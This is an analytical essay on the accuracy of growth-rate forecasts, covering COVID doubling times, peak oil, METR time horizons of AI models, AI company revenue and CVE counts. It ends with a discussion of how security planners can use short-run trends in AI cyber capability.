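Eight months earlier, the most influential estimates of the virus's growth rate had been too low. Park, Cook and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies available by 21 February in *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*. Three published studies estimated a doubling time in Wuhan of 6.4 to 7.4 days, while two preprints estimated 2.9 to 4.6 days. Over 30 days, a doubling time of 7.4 days produces 17-fold growth, compared with 1,300-fold for 2.9 days.

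Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, later estimated a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days and explained why earlier researchers had found slower growth. Some had used cases from before 4 January, when there were few patients, doctors were not yet looking hard for the disease, and several people may have caught it directly from animals. Others had worked backwards from infected travellers found abroad, but very few people from Wuhan had flown abroad.

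Sanche and colleagues used domestic travel instead. Mobile phone data showed that between 40,000 and 140,000 people a day had left Wuhan for other provinces. The researchers estimated a doubling time of 2.4 days from the dates when the first infected travellers reached 26 provinces. A separate model of case counts outside Wuhan's province gave almost the same doubling time. Deaths in the province, which are harder to miss than mild cases, doubled about every three days.

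The faster estimate was better, but a projection from it was still very uncertain. Sanche and colleagues estimated that 18,700 people in Wuhan were infected on 23 January, when the city's lockdown began. They projected that without any control measures, the number would reach 233,400 by the end of the month, with an interval of 38,757 to 778,278. The projection was for only eight days ahead, yet the top of that range is about 20 times the bottom. Nobody can check the projection against what happened, because it assumed no control measures and the city was locked down.

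The slow estimates affected policy in Britain. In March 2020 SAGE's consensus was that the epidemic was doubling every five to six days. On 20 March, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues told government modellers that confirmed cases in the UK and other European countries were doubling about every three days, as they describe in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021). Italian hospital data supported this, and a team at Public Health England had independently found a similar rate. SAGE soon revised its estimate, and Britain went into lockdown within days.

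The difference was especially important because restrictions took at least nine days to show up in the data. In nine days, cases grow eightfold if they double every three days, but only triple if they double every 5.5 days. A government that believed the slower rate would think it had time to try mild restrictions, see how well they worked and then decide on stronger ones.

Pellis and colleagues blame part of the error on how scientists publish. The slower estimates came from well-known research groups and appeared in leading journals, so other researchers kept citing them, and they still dominated the literature a year later. Several of the faster estimates were available only as preprints. In this case, someone who waited for peer review would have used the worse numbers. Pellis and colleagues are partly describing their own success, but Park and colleagues found the same split between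 published studies and preprints at the time in their review.

### Expecting the peak too early

Forecasters can also go wrong by predicting that growth is about to end. The best-known example is the American geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast of US oil production. He drew a bell-shaped curve based on estimates of the total amount of oil that could ever be extracted. Production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970 if it was 200 billion.

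Hubbert's forecast for US oil production was right for nearly four decades. Production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale at a reasonable cost, which raised the limit on production, and output rose to more than 13 million barrels a day.

His forecast for the world failed sooner. It put the peak around 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but production that year was about twice as high and still growing. Others later repeated the prediction with new dates. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected production of conventional oil to start falling before 2010. Total oil production has risen since, but conventional crude roughly levelled off in the 2000s, so part of the dispute is about what counts as oil.

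Hubbert's work covered decades, so it provides little evidence about short-run growth rates. It is more useful as a warning about estimating ceilings. Oil is physically limited, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and technology, and forecasters treated that amount as fixed.

### Time horizons in 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR soon afterwards, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had reported, 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be below 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

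Cotra based her forecast mainly on a long data window. She explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. Reaching 24 hours would require a doubling every 5.7 months from the release of Opus 4.5.

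On 20 February METR published its estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, more than half the growth Cotra had expected by the end of the year had apparently happened in the two and a half months between the two models' releases. She now thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

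Cotra knew that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, so she also looked at individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), jobs that would take people weeks or months. Lee was more cautious in April, writing that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

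Her January forecast was too low, and her revised one looks too high, although METR has changed its tasks since then and a few weeks of the year remain. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the best models at about a human work week, or roughly 40 hours.

METR's data could have supported either forecast. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times, for data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Extending each from Opus 4.5 to the date of the November update gives time horizons of 17, 33 and 80 hours, respectively. The 33-hour projection came closest, but no evidence available in January showed that it would.

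*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post, said that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year but would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), and that they could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, though growth could slow in 2027.

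### Forecasts of AI progress that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. In early 2026, its forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* reports that progress across their quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

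That figure is an average that gives equal weight to each category of prediction. The mean of the individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The forecasters preferred the lower, category-weighted figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters overestimated progress in 2025 and became more cautious during that year, but then underestimated progress in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of them shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. The 3.6 months reported in November is shorter still.

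A much older forecast by Cotra underestimated progress because it took a growth rate from the wrong task. In her long-range model of AI progress, she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the actual figure at about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold improvement. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of an image-recognition task. Researchers had already found the easy improvements there, while the most advanced AI systems still had a lot of room to improve. She had said she was least sure about this part of the model.

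### AI company revenue

In December 2024, Cotra also forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, measured as December revenue multiplied by twelve. She started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, supplied by the organisers of the forecasting survey, and multiplied it by almost four to predict about $17 billion. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

The starting figure may have caused more of the error than the growth rate did. Someone who looked into it told Cotra that revenue at the end of 2024 had been closer to $6.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to that figure would have given about $24 billion and removed about 60 per cent of the error, measured in doublings.

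Planned Obsolescence gives a median forecast of $110 billion for the three companies for December 2026. Cotra describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

December's revenue isn't known yet, but $110 billion will probably prove too low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI and xAI together accounted for roughly $21 billion of the combined figure at the end of 2025, so even if neither had grown since, the total would have been about $90 billion by the summer. Reaching $110 billion would then require growth of less than 25 per cent between August and December, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just risen by 47 per cent.

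An extrapolation from the spring of 2026 would have been far too high. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by 6 April and was doubling every 1.8 months. At that pace it would have passed $150 billion by mid-August, more than twice the actual level. Cotra underestimated a year of growth by using a cautious multiple, but using the latest growth rate instead would have produced an error of similar size in the other direction.

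### What the cases have in common

The next table compares the growth rates forecasters assumed with the rates that followed. The Anthropic row uses the spring extrapolation above, which is an illustration, not a published forecast.

| Case | Assumed doubling time | Later doubling time | Error in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK epidemic, March 2020 | 5–6 days | About 3 days | 1.8 times too slow |
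| UK recorded cases, autumn 2020 | 7 days | 11.3 days | 1.6 times too fast |
| AI company revenue, 2025 | 6.3 months | 4.3 months | 1.4 times too slow |
| Anthropic revenue, from April 2026 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 2 times too fast |
| Time horizon, 2026 | 5.7 months | About 3.9 months | 1.5 times too slow |
| *AI 2027* measures, 2025 | Various | 65% of the predicted pace | 1.5 times too fast |
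| Algorithmic efficiency | 32 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 times too slow |

An error of 1.5 or 2 in a growth rate sounds tolerable, and over one or two doublings it is. If a forecaster projects n doublings and the assumed growth rate is k times the true one, the result is too high by a factor of

2^(n(1 − 1/k))

The UK slide projected four doublings, but the actual doubling time was 1.6 times as long as it assumed, so the projection was 2.8 times too high. A year of doubling every 0.7 months contains 17 doublings, and the same error in the rate would make the result about 85 times too high.

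These forecasts usually took their growth rate from a period or a task that was a poor guide to what followed, such as Wuhan's first few patients, Anthropic's exceptional spring or an old image-recognition task. None failed because of bad arithmetic. Even knowing this, forecasters can't tell in advance whether a rate will prove too high or too low. British advisers assumed growth that was too slow in March 2020 and too fast in September. A longer data window would have improved the forecast of Anthropic's revenue, but it made Cotra's time-horizon forecast worse.

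Several forecasts were also hard to score because people disagreed about what to measure. The UK projection received opposite verdicts depending on whether it was compared with recorded cases or with infections. Cotra's revenue forecast looks much better with a different starting figure, and the verdict on peak oil changes if only conventional oil is counted.

The table has four forecasts that were too slow and three that were too fast, but the cases are not a random sample, so these counts can't be used to tell which error is more common. People remember the UK slide because it was part of a political fight, and peak oil because so many of the predicted dates passed. Few people write about a projection that turned out roughly right and changed nothing. Several of the AI examples are available only because the forecasters published exact numbers and later checked them in public, which makes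 them more likely to appear on a list of errors than forecasters who stay vague. The hindcasts on 53 technologies avoided much of this problem by applying one rule to every series, whether or not anyone remembered it.

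## How should a threat forecast use a short-run doubling time?

A doubling time can appear in three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. "The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026" describes the past. "If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will be 5.9 times as long in a year" is a conditional scenario, and its arithmetic is correct whether or not the trend continues. "There is a 60 per cent chance that it will be at least four times as long in a year" is a forecast. Only a forecast requires a judgement about whether the trend will last and gives readers a probability to check afterwards. The British briefing slide of September 2020 showed a scenario, but commentators later judged it as a forecast.

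### How published assessments handle the difference

AISI says its fitted curve for cyber tasks is not a prediction, but it tracks the trend to help government prepare. Anyone who uses the curve to prepare has to assume something about how long the growth will last, and AISI gives no probability for that. It writes that cyber capabilities will remain a fast-moving target if the current rate persists or accelerates, but it attaches no number or date to this scenario. It also forecasts that British organisations will need to deal with the resulting risks in the coming months. To its credit, it lists what its evidence can't show, including how the pace will change and how well models would do against defended systems.

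The eight-month figure in the summary of AISI's earlier trends report is worded less carefully because the present tense ("is doubling") suggests that growth will continue at that pace.

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, contains no growth rate. Each judgement uses a term from a fixed government scale, on which a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent. NCSC also states the conditions on its forecasts. It sees a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lag or don't change. It says fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by then.

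The fixed vocabulary makes the judgements easier to compare, but several are too vague to score. NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats, and it would be right whether attacks rose by 5 per cent or fiftyfold. A more specific judgement, that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation, has held up so far. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, who says the average fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the median fell from 120 days to 80. The 2025 figures differ by a factor of 40, so the two firms can't be measuring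 the same thing, but both found a large drop.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three kinds of statement separate. On past progress, it says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. (That is at least a tripling, or a doubling in under eight months.) For the years to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and separate forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its summary calls it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. This is an honest account of the evidence, but a planner who can prepare for only one of these futures would also need to know how likely each is.

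### Acting early or acting late

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

The main reason to act early is that defences take time to put in place. An organisation can't replace old equipment or train staff in the few days between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks. AISI adds that access to the strongest models is still controlled but may spread. Many of the usual precautions, such as installing security updates promptly, are worth having even if the trend slows, so a false alarm would do little harm.

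In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue by analogy with defence planning, in which governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11 without first agreeing how likely it is. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it applies to every serious threat, so it doesn't help much in dividing a limited budget between them.

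The case against acting early is that even a real, fast trend may be the wrong thing to spend money on. In 2026 the number of newly published CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) more than doubled, largely because people searched for flaws with AI. But in July, Business Standard reported no rise in the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. The head of threat awareness at the security firm Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets".

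KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the list by 27 November, 45 per cent more than the 224 it gives for 2025. July was therefore too early to conclude that the extra flaws were harmless, but a forecast that exploited flaws would grow as fast as CVEs would have overestimated the rise on this list.

VulnCheck's broader list points to a larger increase. According to Clubic, attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of new flaws, and that share is stable. If the total number of new flaws doubles, a stable share means that twice as many are exploited. The same arithmetic applies to flaws that need fast action, though Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) says that the burden of fixing them stays flat because their share has held steady.

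Rules tied to a specific number can also become outdated. Clubic reports that in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for repairing flaws. Organisations now have to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines reachable from the internet, instead of relying on a severity score alone.

A safety rule can use a level of capability instead of a growth rate. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the "if-then" commitments that AI companies increasingly make to apply safeguards chosen in advance when a model reaches a stated capability. Testers can check a level with one model on one day, whereas measuring a growth rate takes several models and months of data. Choosing a sensible level still requires some idea of how capability leads to harm.

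### When should a faster trend change the schedule?

Suppose an organisation reviews its defences every six months. If the length of task that AI attackers can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows 1.7-fold between reviews. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold. Whether this difference matters depends on the organisation's safety margin, meaning how much capability can grow before the defences become inadequate. With a margin of M, a doubling time of T and a delay of L between a review and the resulting upgrades, the longest safe interval between reviews is

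R = T · log₂ M − L

The table assumes that upgrades are immediate, so L is zero.

| Safety margin | Longest interval, 8-month doubling | Longest interval, 4.7-month doubling | Are six-month reviews enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 months | 2.7 months | No, at either rate |
| 2-fold | 8.0 months | 4.7 months | Only at the slower rate |
| 3-fold | 12.7 months | 7.4 months | Yes, at both rates |

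The organisation therefore needs to settle which trend is right only if the margin is between 1.7 and 2.4, because outside that range both trends should lead to the same schedule. If upgrades take two months, the range becomes 2.0 to 3.3.

Inside the range, the decision depends on costs. Take a twofold margin and immediate upgrades. At the faster rate, the defences are inadequate for the last 1.3 months before each review, or 2.6 months a year. Reviewing every four months would prevent this and require one extra review a year. If a review costs £1 million and each month of inadequate defences costs £2 million on average, keeping the old schedule costs £5.2 million a year if the faster trend is real. The extra review is worth paying for if the probability of the faster trend, p, satisfies

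p × 5.2 > 1

so any probability above 19 per cent is enough. The trend doesn't have to be well established.

The same calculation can include objections to acting early. If a false alarm also does £2 million of damage to the security team's credibility, the required probability rises to 42 per cent. If a month of inadequate defences costs only £200,000, the extra review isn't worth paying for even if the faster trend is certain. These costs are invented, but an organisation can estimate its own more easily than it can settle a dispute about AI progress.

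Expressing the margin in terms of task length is harder. Some defences weaken gradually as attackers manage longer tasks, while others hold until a model finds one particular flaw. Capability doesn't grow smoothly either. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. The improvement came without the release of a new model, and a fixed timetable could have missed it for months.

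Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast. An organisation could keep its six-month reviews and add an extra one only when a model passes a chosen test.

Rescheduling reviews is no longer realistic for the simulated-theft trends. At 1.3 months per doubling, the simulated amount stolen grows 24-fold in six months, and at 0.7 months it grows 380-fold. At the faster rate, a twofold margin would require a review every three weeks. A DeFi service that took such a trend seriously would do better to limit how much money can leave a contract in a day, because that limit works however capable the attacker is.

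### From a capability trend to expected losses

A doubling time for capability says nothing about how many people will attack, whom they will choose or what the victims will lose. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models that add these missing parts, one for each type of attack. Each model estimates yearly losses from four factors:

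expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using past cases, threat intelligence and expert review. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. In a Delphi study of one type of attack, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates for all nine types of attack. A prompt in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), asks the language model to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI can solve consistently, and to estimate how often a given type of attacker with that AI would succeed at one step of an attack, allowing for the time people spend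 correcting the AI's mistakes.

Finally, the researchers drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates (a Monte Carlo simulation) to get a range of possible losses.

A threat forecast can use the capability trend to estimate when AI will reach each benchmark score, and a risk model to estimate the expected loss at that score. A single doubling time combines these two estimates. When they are kept separate, slower growth changes only the dates.

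Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If AI increases the number of attackers 1.5-fold, the attempts per attacker 2-fold, the chance of success 1.5-fold and the loss per success 1.2-fold, the expected loss grows 5.4-fold to $5.4 million a year, although no factor has more than doubled. Only the chance of success has a fixed ceiling, 100 per cent, which is 50 times its starting value.

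The errors in the four increases also multiply. If each increase has a 90 per cent range of a factor of two either way, and the errors are independent, the range for the total is roughly a factor of four either way, from $1.4 million to $22 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range widens to a factor of 16 either way.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected loss, and it generally rose considerably further once AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the experts and were more confident, so using them for the other eight models may have made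 the results too low and too certain.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their model's exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which estimates they disagree about, which is probably the best use of such a model for now. The model is also limited because its results stop changing once AI solves every task in both benchmarks.

### A vulnerability forecast and its score

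The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many security flaws will be listed as CVEs each year. The forecast doesn't count attacks, but anyone can check it because it has a number, a range and a date.

FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 CVEs for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives the final count as 49,972. That is within the published range, although the article describes it as just above the upper limit. The central forecast was 8.9 per cent too low. Repeating the 2024 total, about 41,000 by FIRST's figures, would have been 18 per cent too low, about twice the error.

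The forecast's error for 2025 depends on which count is used. FIRST (2026) reports an error of 7.48 per cent, but the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 vulnerabilities for the year, which would make the error 4.8 per cent.

For 2026, FIRST adopted a new method with much wider intervals. Its median forecast was 59,427 CVEs, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, or from about half the median to about twice the median. In its announcement, FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible" without giving a probability, which mixed a scenario into the forecast. It described the outlook to 2028 as continued growth, although its median for 2027 was 51,018, 14 per cent lower than for 2026.

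There were 20,293 CVEs in the first four months of the year (Gamblin, 2026), only 2 per cent above a third of the forecast's published median. The forecast seemed to be failing by May because *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* compared that count with a monthly model that totalled 43,757 for the year, and found it 46 per cent higher than expected.

Gamblin attributed most of the excess to GitHub and VulnCheck, which were expanding their cataloguing. GitHub was also adding many older flaws. The revised forecast of 65,632 assumed that publication would continue at about its current pace. In June, Help Net Security reported that FIRST also expected about 66,000.

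Both revisions were far too low. Gamblin had projected 5,784 CVEs for October, and Epoch AI counted 17,001. The year's total reached 109,348 by 5 December, and at November's pace it will pass FIRST's original upper limit around 20 December. Better cataloguing could reasonably explain the spring's growth, but AI became more important later. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers as saying that AI searches account for most of this year's growth. VulnCheck attributes only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the total, so the rest must come from many other people and companies.

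Extrapolating the recent growth rate would have worked better than assuming a constant pace, but only for a short time. Monthly CVEs tripled between April and October, doubling every 3.8 months. At that rate, November would have had about 20,400 CVEs, but it had 17,223, hardly more than October. One month is too little to show that growth has levelled off.

Two years are also too few to judge FIRST's intervals. Even if they were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of two 90 per cent intervals missed. FIRST has already provided a record that others can use to find out where its forecast went wrong, which nobody can do for a trend line published without a date or a probability.

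### A model statement

A trend can be reported with a limit on how far ahead to project it, and two doublings is a reasonable maximum. If the true growth rate is between half and one and a half times the estimate, a projection of two doublings is wrong by at most a factor of two. Five of the seven past estimates compared in the last section were within that range. The projection should also cover no more time than the data window does, because beyond that point error in the estimated rate contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

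For the simulated thefts measured by Xiao and colleagues, two doublings take 2.6 months. Their published range reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of models, so the statement below instead gives a range based on different assumptions about the contracts and the earliest theft.

In simulated attacks on smart contracts, the money that leading AI models could take doubled about every 1.3 months in the year to November 2025. This estimate rests on at most ten models and 34 contracts that thieves robbed after 1 March 2025 (20 contracts for the newest model). Other reasonable assumptions about the contracts and the first successful theft give doubling times of 1.05 to 1.9 months, a sensitivity range rather than a 90 per cent interval. The 1.9-month figure leaves out the two richest contracts and uses only the first and last results. Models cannot take more than the test contracts hold,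 and all DeFi contracts together hold about $100 billion. The trend supports projections of simulated theft for up to 2.6 months after the newest model's release, but does not support projections of real losses. A test of old and new models on the same fresh set of contracts would refute the trend if it found a doubling time longer than 2.6 months.
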